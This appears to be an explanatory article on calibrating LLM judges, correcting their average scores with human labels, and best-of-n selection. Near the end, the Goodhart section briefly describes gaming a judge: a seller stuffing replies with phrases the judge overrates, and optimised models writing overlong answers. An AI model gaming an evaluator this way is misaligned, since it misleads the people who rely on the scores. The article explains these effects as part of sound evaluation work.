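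Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found overconfidence in most of the 14 judges they tested on JudgeBench. They measured confidence as the number the judge stated from 0 to 100, as the token probability, and as the share of ten repeated votes that went to the winning answer. GPT-4.1 was right 63 per cent of the time, and its expected calibration error (ECE) on the three measures was 0.26, 0.34 and 0.35. At that accuracy, an ECE of 0.35 implies that the winning answer got about 98 per cent of the votes on average, so the votes were nearly unanimous even when GPT-4.1 was wrong.

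These figures may exaggerate the problem. One judge, Mistral-Nemo, had an accuracy of 20 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers. The study may have counted a verdict as wrong if it changed with the order of the answers, or if the software couldn't read it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) measured 72 per cent for GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark, nine points higher, which would shrink the gap but not close it.

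The judges in the 2025 study are also old by now. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, was wrong on only 2.0 per cent of its JudgeBench verdicts and 3.5 per cent of its RewardBench verdicts when its confidence was 0.9 or more. So some recent judges are right nine times in ten or more at that level of confidence, at least on these kinds of pairs.

A low ECE can also mean that the test was easy. A judge that always states 0.95 has an ECE of 0.05 on a set where it is right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.35 on a set where it is right 60 per cent of the time. The shop therefore has to measure calibration on its own replies.

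### Recalibrating a score

Developers can often correct overconfident scores without changing the judge. They collect responses with human labels, fit a map from the judge's scores to observed accuracy, and apply it to new scores.

Temperature scaling, the simplest method, converts a score s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With T = 2, the odds become 3 to 1 and the score becomes 0.75. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small model trained to compare answers with a reference answer. Its scores were already reasonably calibrated, and a T of 1.75 made their calibration almost perfect.

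Platt scaling adds a shift:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b))).

The software chooses a and b to minimise the log loss, which heavily penalises confident errors. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.38. The shift is useful for a judge that is too generous at every level.

The same kind of curve can turn a gap between two scores into a probability. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) fitted one number per judge to human choices, and the resulting probabilities were approximately calibrated for most combinations of judge and dataset. This result covers only pairs where both the human and the judge picked a winner. In 11.6 per cent of decisive comparisons, the judge picked the answer it had scored lower.

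Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled responses by score, and when a group is less accurate than the group below it, it merges the two and gives both their combined accuracy. In Landesberg's test, A won 53 per cent of the pairs with elicited probabilities around 0.43 but only 46 per cent of those around 0.69. If the two bins were the same size, isotonic regression would set both to about 0.50.

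This flexibility is risky with few labels. In the group of 25 items mentioned above, the fitted map produced only 0s and 1s. A block of responses that all happen to be correct gets a score of 1, and a gate then treats every new response in that range as certain to be correct. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* recommends limiting how close the scores can get to 0 and 1, or not gating on such a small group.

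*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) calls Platt scaling the most robust default for judges. In the paper's tests, isotonic regression overfitted when the scores took only a few distinct values, which is common with LLM judges.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) was better suited to isotonic regression because it had 330 evaluations from an expert panel. The study's three LLM judges were stricter than the panel. Recalibration removed the average difference, as isotonic regression always does on the data used for the fit. It also narrowed the range of scores, because the low scores rose while the maximum stayed at 5.

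None of these methods helps the shop choose between two replies. Temperature scaling keeps all scores in the same order, as does Platt scaling when a is positive, so neither changes the AUROC. Isotonic regression also keeps the order, except that it can create ties. But a cut-off does need to change with the scores. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling but left the cut-off at 0.5, the share of answers accepted fell from 74 to 37 per cent, and the total cost of the decisions rose.

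### Linear probes

A judge's activations, the numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token, may contain information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear probe to the activations for the last token, usually from a middle layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to estimate the chance that the verdict is right. They chose the weights that gave the lowest Brier score on pairs with known answers.

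These are the reported ECEs for Llama 70B. Of the three sets, only the correctness pairs come from the same collection as the training data.

| Test set | Stated confidence | Share of ten votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness pairs | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe needs only one run of the judge, so it uses about a tenth as much compute as ten votes. The probe did worse on RewardBench, which is easier. Radharapu and colleagues think the probe was underconfident there, while the judge's usual high confidence happened to match its high accuracy.

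The low ECEs make the probe look more useful than it is. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts on JudgeBench was between 0.52 and 0.71 across seven judges. For Llama 70B it was 0.58, about the same as for stated confidence. The probe gave that judge a much more realistic level of confidence but, like the program that gives every reply 0.7, didn't make it much clearer which verdicts to trust.

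Developers also need labelled verdicts and access to the activations, which rules out models available only through an ordinary API. They may need to fit a new probe whenever the judge changes. Trying a simpler correction first makes sense. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), where models predicted their own success at answering questions, stated confidence after isotonic regression was competitive with a linear probe.

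### Using a correction on another task

The shop might recalibrate its judge on replies about returns and then use the same map for billing. Afrin and Shihab tested this kind of transfer on 40 items from each of eight areas, including maths, coding, summarising and general knowledge. For the main results, eight small judges scored answers from a small model. The researchers fitted each map on 24 items from one area and tested it on 24 from another, which gave 448 transfers.

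| Method | Source of labels | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Another area | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | Another area | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | Another area | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new area | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new area | 9% |

"Worse" means a higher Brier score than the raw scores had. That standard is easy to beat, because the raw scores had a mean Brier score of 0.414, and always answering 0.5 gets 0.25. The best method in the table only brought the mean down to about 0.243. So using 16 local labels mostly removed the judges' overconfidence and left scores barely more informative than a constant 0.5.

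Platt scaling probably transferred badly because its shift depends on the share of answers that are correct in the original area. In about a fifth of the fits, the slope a was almost zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same score. That score would be roughly the accuracy in the original area, so it would be wrong in any area with a different accuracy.

Stronger judges gained less from a correction fitted in another area. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a raw Brier score of 0.232 (lower is better). Platt scaling fitted in another area raised that score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the same area lowered it by 0.052 and never made it worse. These results cover only one judge and small test sets, but they suggest that a company shouldn't apply somebody else's correction to a good judge without checking it.

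A judge's answers can be equally accurate in two areas even though its scores are calibrated in only one. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which half of the scores are 0.25 and half are 0.75. In one area, 25 per cent of the answers scored 0.25 and 75 per cent of those scored 0.75 are correct. In the other area, these shares are reversed. Half of the answers are correct in each area, but the scores are perfectly calibrated in the first and off by 0.5 in the second. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new area from unlabelled data alone, unless it makes assumptions about how the areas are related.

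A calibration map fitted on the right task can still be inaccurate if there are too few labels. Li and colleagues applied temperature scaling to JEV, a judge that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. The best temperature was 0.65 on RewardBench, where JEV seemed too cautious, and 4.45 on HaluEval, a set of answers to check against evidence. On new items, scaling improved log loss on HaluEval but worsened it on RewardBench and JudgeBench.

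### When the share of good responses changes

A score can become misleading even if the judge's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose the shop's judge accepts 90 per cent of good replies and 30 per cent of bad ones. If 800 of 1,000 replies are good, it accepts 720 good replies and 60 bad ones, so 92 per cent of the accepted replies are good. The shop might reasonably label every accepted reply "0.92".

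Then the shop launches a new product, and only 400 of the next 1,000 replies are good. The judge accepts 360 good replies and 180 bad ones, so only 67 per cent of the accepted replies are good, although the judge's error rates haven't changed and the label is still 0.92.

In general, if a share π of the responses is good, the chance that an accepted response is good is

P(good | accepted) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

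where TPR is the judge's true positive rate and FPR is the share of bad responses that it accepts. An acceptance by this judge always multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. Odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1 in the first case, and odds of 2 to 3 become 2 to 1 in the second.

The shop could correct the label if it knew the new share of good replies and knew that the error rates had stayed the same. They rarely do, because a new product also brings new kinds of mistakes. Afrin and Shihab tried a method that estimates the new share from unlabelled scores. It worked in simulations where only the share changed, lowering the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, but in the real transfers it made the scores worse 49 per cent of the time.

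### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

Confidence can still help decide which replies need a second check. Li and colleagues tested this by accepting JEV's verdict when its highest probability reached a cut-off and sending the other items to GPT-6. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6.

JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 3,744 of 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval. It was right on 94.7 per cent of these, and GPT-6 was right on 94.4 per cent. On the other 1,106 items, JEV was right 67.7 per cent of the time and GPT-6 75.0 per cent. So GPT-6 was worth paying for mainly when JEV was unsure.

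When JEV gave a verdict a probability of 1, it was right 97.8 per cent of the time. JEV and GPT-6 were either both right or both wrong on all but 2 of those 2,332 items, so sending them to GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of the errors.

Li and colleagues then fixed a cut-off of 0.9 and applied it to 1,610 new pairs. The combination sent 31.5 per cent of the pairs to GPT-6 and cost 41 per cent as much as using GPT-6 alone. It got 93.4 per cent of the pairs right, compared with 92.5 per cent for GPT-6 alone, because JEV was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong. However, most of the pairs came from RewardBench. On the JudgeBench pairs, the combination sent 65 per cent to GPT-6 and was 0.7 percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone.

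The right cut-off depends on the task, so Li and colleagues recommend choosing it with about 100 local labels. For each possible cut-off, the shop would record whether the combination did better or worse than the stronger judge on each item. It would then calculate

d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n,

where d̄ is the mean difference in accuracy, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of items. The shop would pick the lowest cut-off for which this is at least −0.02. The formula is a cautious estimate of the difference, so the rule is designed to keep any loss within two points. When Li and colleagues used d̄ alone in simulations, the chosen cut-off lost more than two points 40 to 50 per cent of the time. With the cautious estimate and about 100 labels, this happened about 5 per cent of the time.

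They also tried the method live on 570 pairs from two new sets that were hard for JEV. The rule set cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.99, which sent 74 per cent of the pairs to GPT-6. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2 per cent and saved about a quarter of the fee. JEV alone would have scored 76.1 per cent.

Escalation is less reliable when the first judge is confident but wrong. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers, JEV's error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or more was 1.5 per cent when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9 per cent when the worse answer was more elaborate. A shop whose bot gives long, polished wrong answers would need a stricter cut-off.

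No confidence cut-off would have helped in a test by Li and colleagues, where three judges looked for hallucinations in 200 general responses without any documents to check them against. The judges' average confidence was above 0.9, but they agreed with the human labels only slightly more often than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 0.91 |
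| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 |

JEV's AUROC for detecting its own errors was 0.498, so its confident verdicts were no more likely to be right than its unsure ones. Some of the disagreement may come from wrong labels, and Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 on these responses. On summaries, where the judges could read the original document, agreement was higher, at about 69 per cent. The two sets also differed in other ways, but a shop that wants to rely on its judge's confidence should at least give the judge the documents the answers depend on, such as the returns policy.

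## Correcting an average score with human labels

The shop can estimate what share of this month's replies were good without knowing which ones were. People label a sample of replies to measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, and the shop uses those error rates to correct the judge's average, though not its individual verdicts.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Take the judge that accepts 90 per cent of good replies and 30 per cent of bad ones, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.9 and its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.7. If a share π of the replies is good, the judge should accept a share

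p = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − TNR).

If half of the replies are good, the judge accepts 0.45 + 0.15, or 60 per cent, which is 10 points too many. If the bot improves until 60 per cent of its replies are good, the judge accepts 0.54 + 0.12, or 66 per cent. The measured gain is therefore 6 points when the real gain is 10. The real gain is multiplied by a shrinkage factor of TPR + TNR − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is 0.6 for this judge, 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

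When 75 per cent of replies are good, the two kinds of error cancel out. Above that, the raw score is too low. For example, a bot that gives good replies 95 per cent of the time gets a raw score of 87 per cent.

Solving the equation for π gives the correction:

π = (p + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.30 / 0.6, or 0.50, and 0.66 becomes 0.60. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

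The formula is exact if the shop knows both error rates. In practice, the shop has to estimate them from a human-labelled sample, which can lead to impossible results. If the judge accepts only 27 per cent of replies, for example, the corrected share is −5 per cent, which Lee and colleagues would report as 0.

### Why more verdicts don't replace human labels

Lee and colleagues also give a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true share in about 95 per cent of repeated studies. It is roughly the corrected estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of

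[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/m₀ + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J².

Here n is the number of replies that only the judge has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good replies in the human-labelled sample. The published version also makes minor adjustments for small samples.

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 replies and accepts 600, and people label another 200, of which 100 are good. The corrected estimate is 50 per cent, plus or minus 10.3 points. If the judge scores 100,000 replies instead, the margin only falls to 9.0 points, because extra verdicts shrink just the first term in the brackets and the other two depend on the human labels. Dividing by J² then multiplies the sum of the three terms by 2.8 for this judge, and by 25 for a judge with a J of 0.2.

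Without the correction, the shop would report 60 per cent plus or minus 3 points, an interval that excludes the true value of 50. More verdicts would narrow the interval but leave it centred on the wrong number. In simulations with the same error rates, Lee and colleagues found that uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, except near the point where the two errors cancel. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

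They say that it takes about 200 labels to get an interval less than 0.1 wide with this judge when the raw score is 0.3 and the number of verdicts is unlimited. The judge accepts 30 per cent of bad replies, so a raw score of 0.3 means that hardly any replies are good, and the interval is short partly because it can't go below 0. Even then, their formula gives an interval of 0 to 0.13 for 200 labels (100 of each kind), and it takes about 360 to get below 0.1. If half of a bot's replies are good, it takes about 640.

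The shop can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by choosing how many good and bad replies to include. If nearly all replies are good, the judge's error rate on good replies matters most, so the sample should contain more of those. Lee and colleagues start with about 10 labels of each kind, use them to roughly estimate the error rates, and then choose the split. This is hard to do in practice because nobody knows whether a reply is good until someone has labelled it.

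A team with 200 human labels could also estimate the share of good replies without the judge. If people label 200 random replies and find 100 good, the estimate is 50 per cent, plus or minus 6.9 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't achieve a margin that small with this judge, however many verdicts it uses.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on good and bad responses must be right at least 85 per cent of the time before the correction can do better than the same number of human labels alone. At 90 per cent, the correction does better only when between 17 and 83 per cent of responses are good. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, treating the human votes as the truth. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

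### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan-Gladen does badly in the shop's example because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. The labelled sample also shows directly that about half the replies are good, but the formula doesn't use this.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does. It starts from the judge's average over all the unlabelled replies and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the labelled ones:

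estimate = judge's mean on unlabelled replies + mean of (human − judge) on labelled replies.

In the example, the judge accepts 60 per cent of the unlabelled replies. In the labelled sample, it accepts 90 of the 100 good replies and 30 of the 100 bad ones, which is also 60 per cent. People accept 50 per cent of that sample, so the shop subtracts 10 points from the judge's score on the unlabelled replies and gets an estimate of 50 per cent. The shop doesn't have to calculate error rates, and the method also works for scores that aren't just pass or fail.

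PPI can still be worse than human labels alone if the judge is poor, because the correction adds the judge's noise. A refined version, PPI++, limits how much the judge counts:

estimate = human mean + λ × (judge's mean on unlabelled replies − judge's mean on labelled replies).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the human labels. The software picks the λ that gives the smallest variance. A useless judge gets a λ near 0, so in large samples PPI++ is never worse than human labels alone. For the shop's judge, the best λ is about 0.52.

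These are the 95 per cent margins that the formulas give for the shop, with 200 human labels and half of the replies good.

| Method | 1,000 judge verdicts | Unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.3 points | ±8.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | ±6.9 points |
| PPI | ±6.8 points | ±6.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.7 points | ±5.5 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this ranking of the corrections holds generally. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested overstated claims.) In large samples, PPI's variance is never larger than Rogan-Gladen's, and the two variances are equal only if the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance that any standard method can achieve without further information about the replies.

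The difference is largest for weak judges. In simulations with 2,000 items, Chen and colleagues gave the judge true positive and true negative rates of 0.6, so J was only 0.2. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The PPI++ intervals were also typically 35 to 55 per cent narrower than those from ordinary PPI.

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth, so a corrected score keeps any bias that the raters have.

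### Results with real judges

GLIDE, an open-source library from the company Emerton Data, implements several versions of PPI. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested it on R-Judge, a set of 568 conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had labelled 52.5 per cent of the conversations risky and the rest safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the judge, labelled 65.5 per cent risky, so its average was 13 points too high.

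Martinon and colleagues hid all but 100 of the expert labels, estimated the share of risky conversations, and repeated this 1,000 times with different samples. They compared human labels alone with three versions of PPI. The first was plain PPI++. The second applied PPI++ separately within five areas, such as finance and programming, and combined the results. The third had people label more of the conversations on which the judge was unsure, then reweighted the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

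| Method | Width of 90% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.164 | 100 |
| PPI++ | 0.137 | 143 |
| More labels where the judge is unsure | 0.135 | 148 |
| PPI++ by area | 0.131 | 157 |

All four methods produced intervals that contained the true share about as often as they should, so the corrections removed the 13-point bias. Their intervals were 16 to 20 per cent narrower than those from human labels alone. Using the judge alone gave the narrowest intervals, 0.066 wide, but they rarely contained the true share.

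The test favoured PPI in one respect. PPI assumes that the labelled items are a random sample from the population of interest, and Martinon and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same 568 conversations. A company that mainly labels replies that customers complained about would break this assumption. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 labels for the usual intervals, and at least 50 in each group when the method works by group. For smaller samples, the library calculates the interval by resampling the data.

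The gains can also disappear. Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they used a tenth of these as human labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90 per cent intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++. By the textbook formula, an average of 41 to 49 human votes alone has an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. So PPI++ did far better than Rogan-Gladen, but even then the judges apparently added nothing to the human votes.

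*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon used PPI to decide whether to launch a change to a shopping app's search in India. A language model rewrote customers' queries, many of which mixed Hindi and English, and the team needed to know whether the results became more relevant. It had a few days of software engineers' time for labelling. With 100 human-labelled queries and about 8,400 judged only by a model, the method picked the best of three versions, and a later test on live customers confirmed the choice. This is encouraging, but a single correct choice among three could easily be luck.

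Extra verdicts also helped little in their tests on a public set of product searches. With 30 human labels alone, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 300 queries scored by Claude 3 Sonnet cut it to 3.45, but it was 3.67 with 3,000 and 4.45 again with 60,000. Extra verdicts shouldn't make an estimate worse, so the increase is probably due to chance or to the choice of λ. Divekar and Majumder recommend about 100 unlabelled queries for each labelled one.

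They also used the same labelled queries to recalibrate the judge and then to correct its average score, which can make the judge's errors look smaller than they are. A team that tunes its judge should use one set of labels for tuning and another for correcting the average.

### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

In the R-Judge test, 100 labels did the work of about 150. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that a much bigger saving is often impossible. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. However many verdicts there are, no unbiased correction can make the labels worth more than

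1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. The shop's judge has a ρ² of 0.375 when half of the replies are good, so its 200 labels can be worth at most 320.

The main result is that a judge no better than the model it judges can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives good responses, ρ² can't be more than 0.5. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels.

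This is because bad responses from a good model are rare, so even a few mistaken verdicts are enough to obscure them. In the earlier example with 900 good replies out of 1,000, the judge made 50 mistakes of each kind. Its ρ² is 0.20, so using it can save a fifth of the human labels. If all 100 of its mistakes were rejections of good replies, ρ² would rise to 0.44.

This limit matters most for new models, because the available judges are often no better than the model being tested. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that adding a judge rarely helped more than doubling the number of labels would have. It did so only when one of the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Those models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models people use.

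The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. For example, a judge that can read the returns policy may agree with people on 98 per cent of replies from a bot that is right only 80 per cent of the time. The theorem also covers only methods that don't use the content of the prompts, so correcting separately by topic, as in the R-Judge test, can do a little better.

Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge with a high agreement rate can still be biased. A judge that agrees with people 90 per cent of the time could, on average, score one model 10 points too high and another 10 points too low. Without a correction, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be right only if their true averages differ by more than 20 points.

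### When the labelled sample comes from somewhere else

Rogan-Gladen's one real advantage over PPI is that it can still use old human labels after the share of good replies changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. In the earlier example, a new product cut the share of good replies from 80 to 40 per cent while the judge's error rates stayed the same, so it accepted 54 per cent of the new replies. If all the human labels date from before the launch, Rogan-Gladen gives 0.24 / 0.6, or 40 per cent, which is correct. PPI adds the old 2-point difference between humans and the judge, and gets 56 per cent.

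The difference between human and judge scores depends on the share of good replies, but the judge's error rates don't have to. Lee and colleagues therefore describe their method as robust to distribution shift, meaning that the labelled responses can differ from the ones being scored. In their simulation, the true share of good replies is 0.5 and the share in the labelled sample varies from 0.25 to 0.75. Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased across this range, while the other methods they test don't.

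However, the simulation keeps the judge's error rates fixed, which Lee and colleagues state as an assumption. They justify it by saying that people usually use the same judge and prompt on both sets. That doesn't guarantee the same error rates, because the new responses may contain mistakes that are harder for the judge to catch. Lee and colleagues mention that features such as length and style could affect the verdict, and suggest an extension that accounts for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also has a version that lets the error rates vary between groups of responses.

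The assumption matters most when a company compares two systems. Suppose the shop estimates its judge's error rates on the old bot and then tests a new one. Half of each bot's replies are good, but the new bot's bad replies are more polished, so the judge rejects 50 per cent of them instead of 70. It accepts 0.45 + 0.25, or 70 per cent, of the new bot's replies. Correcting with the old error rates puts the share of good replies at 0.40 / 0.6, or 67 per cent, when it is really 50 per cent.

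The correction moves the new bot's score slightly closer to the truth but makes the comparison between the two bots less accurate. The true gain is zero, but the raw scores, 60 and 70, differ by 10 points, and the corrected scores, 50 and 67, differ by 17. With enough verdicts and labels from the old bot, the shop would also get a narrow confidence interval around 17.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the general formula. If system A is corrected with error rates from system B, the error in its estimate approaches

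[π × (TPR_A − TPR_B) − (1 − π) × (TNR_A − TNR_B)] / J_B

as the samples grow, where π is the true share of good responses from A. For the new bot, this is −0.5 × (−0.2) / 0.6, or 0.17. A judge with a small J turns even a slight mismatch into a large error.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, using a third of them as the labelled sample. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. The judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and assessed whether it led to the correct answer. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The estimates below use Mistral Large as the judge.

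| Method | Labels from | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | None | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen | Both models | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | Both models | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The judge accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. The raw verdicts therefore favoured Qwen, and correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates made this bias much worse. The corrected estimate of Gemma's accuracy was 24 per cent, when the true figure was 77 per cent. Anyone who trusted the interval would have been very confident, and wrong, that Qwen was the more accurate model.

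PPI++ picked the right winner but overstated the lead, and its interval also missed the true value. An unlucky split of the questions is a likely reason. PPI++ is unbiased when the labelled sample is random, and it made nearly the same error with another judge on the same split.

This was a hard case because the judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and many judges do better. The test also compared a verdict on the reasoning with a label for the final answer, so some of the judge's "errors" on Gemma may have come from correct answers with incomplete reasoning. But a milder version of the same problem appeared on the maths questions, where the judge did better. The true gap there was 0.3 points in Gemma's favour, but the shared correction gave −8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

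Switching to PPI++ still requires labels from both systems. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes Rogan-Gladen if it borrows labels from another system and λ is set to keep the estimate unbiased under the assumption of equal error rates. Any method that shares labels in this way has to divide by J.

Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates for each system, with intervals, and checking whether J differs between systems. A clear difference is a good reason not to share labels, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. On the maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the shared correction still failed. When J is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim, and warns against picking the method that gives the most favourable result.

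The shop therefore has to label a random sample of replies from each version of its bot, which is expensive. With 200 labels and 1,000 judge verdicts for each version, PPI++ gives a margin of error of about 8 points on the difference between them, so the shop couldn't confirm a gain of 5. Having both versions answer the same questions can narrow the margin. Reusing old labels would be cheaper, but it is especially risky if the shop trained the new version on the judge's scores, because that training can change the judge's error rates.

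## Picking the highest-scoring response

The shop can also use the judge to improve what customers see. The bot writes several replies to each question, and the software sends the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n selection, where n is the number of replies. Correcting the judge's average doesn't help here, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the same reply on top. The judge's errors affect the choice only when they differ from one reply to the next.

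### Selecting errors along with quality

Suppose each reply's score is S = Q + E, where Q is its quality and E is the judge's error. Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. This judge is unbiased because its errors average zero over all replies.

The bot writes 16 replies to a question. The highest of 16 draws from this distribution is 1.77 on average, so a perfect selector would send a reply with an average quality of 1.77. The scores are more spread out than the qualities, because their variance is 1 + 1 = 2. The highest score therefore averages 1.77 × √2, or 2.50. For normal variables with means of 0, the average quality of replies with score s is

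s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)),

which is half of s here. So the winning reply has an average quality of 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error. The judge is unbiased over all replies but overrates the winners, because a reply is more likely to win if the judge happens to overrate it.

Selection still helps a lot, since randomly chosen replies have an average quality of 0. But if the shop measured its gain by the scores of the replies it sent, it would report twice the real gain. Because of the scoring errors, the shop would also need about 100 replies per question to get the quality that a perfect selector gets from 16.

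In this model, a judge achieves a share of the possible gain equal to the correlation between its scores and quality. Here both are 0.71. The two are equal for any number of replies, provided the correlation is measured across replies to the same question.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a Goodhart effect can arise.

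The calculation above is an example of regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because a person who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for it. The shop could halve every score, for example, to get a fair estimate of the winner's quality. Such a correction wouldn't change which reply wins unless the judge is noisier on some kinds of reply than on others.

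Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection picks responses so unusual that the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. Suppose longer answers are always better in the data used to train a reward model, so the model learns to reward length. If the shop's bot then writes a thousand replies, a 600-word reply may score highest even though a customer returning a kettle wants a short answer. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

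Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing what made it a good sign. Informative replies tend to be long, so length predicts quality. But if the shop instructs its bot to write at least 200 words, the bot can reach that length by padding. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only when someone intervenes, so choosing among finished replies doesn't count. Gao and colleagues also apply it to selecting replies for a feature that merely correlates with quality.

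Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. A company trying to sell the shop a new bot could find out which judge the shop uses and fill the bot's replies with phrases the judge overrates. The shop would then pick the wrong bot, even if its judge had worked well on replies from honest sellers.

### When a few errors are very large

Normally distributed errors do limited damage because very large ones are extremely rare, so a reply usually has to be good to get a very high score. The outcome can be quite different if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution.

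Suppose a judge measures quality perfectly, except that it adds 10 points for a quirk found in one reply in 100. The quirk might be citing a consumer law, whether or not the law is relevant. A reply with the quirk will outscore almost any reply without it.

| Replies per question | Chance that none has the quirk | Average gain in quality | Gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
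| 100 | 37% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 13% | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Writing more replies makes the result worse at first, because one of them is more likely to have the quirk. In this example, the result would eventually improve again, because with thousands of replies, many would have the quirk and the judge would pick the best of those. If the judge's errors are truly heavy-tailed, the result doesn't recover, because one overrated reply usually has a far larger error than the rest. An extremely high score is then almost no evidence of quality, and the chosen reply is about as good as a random one.

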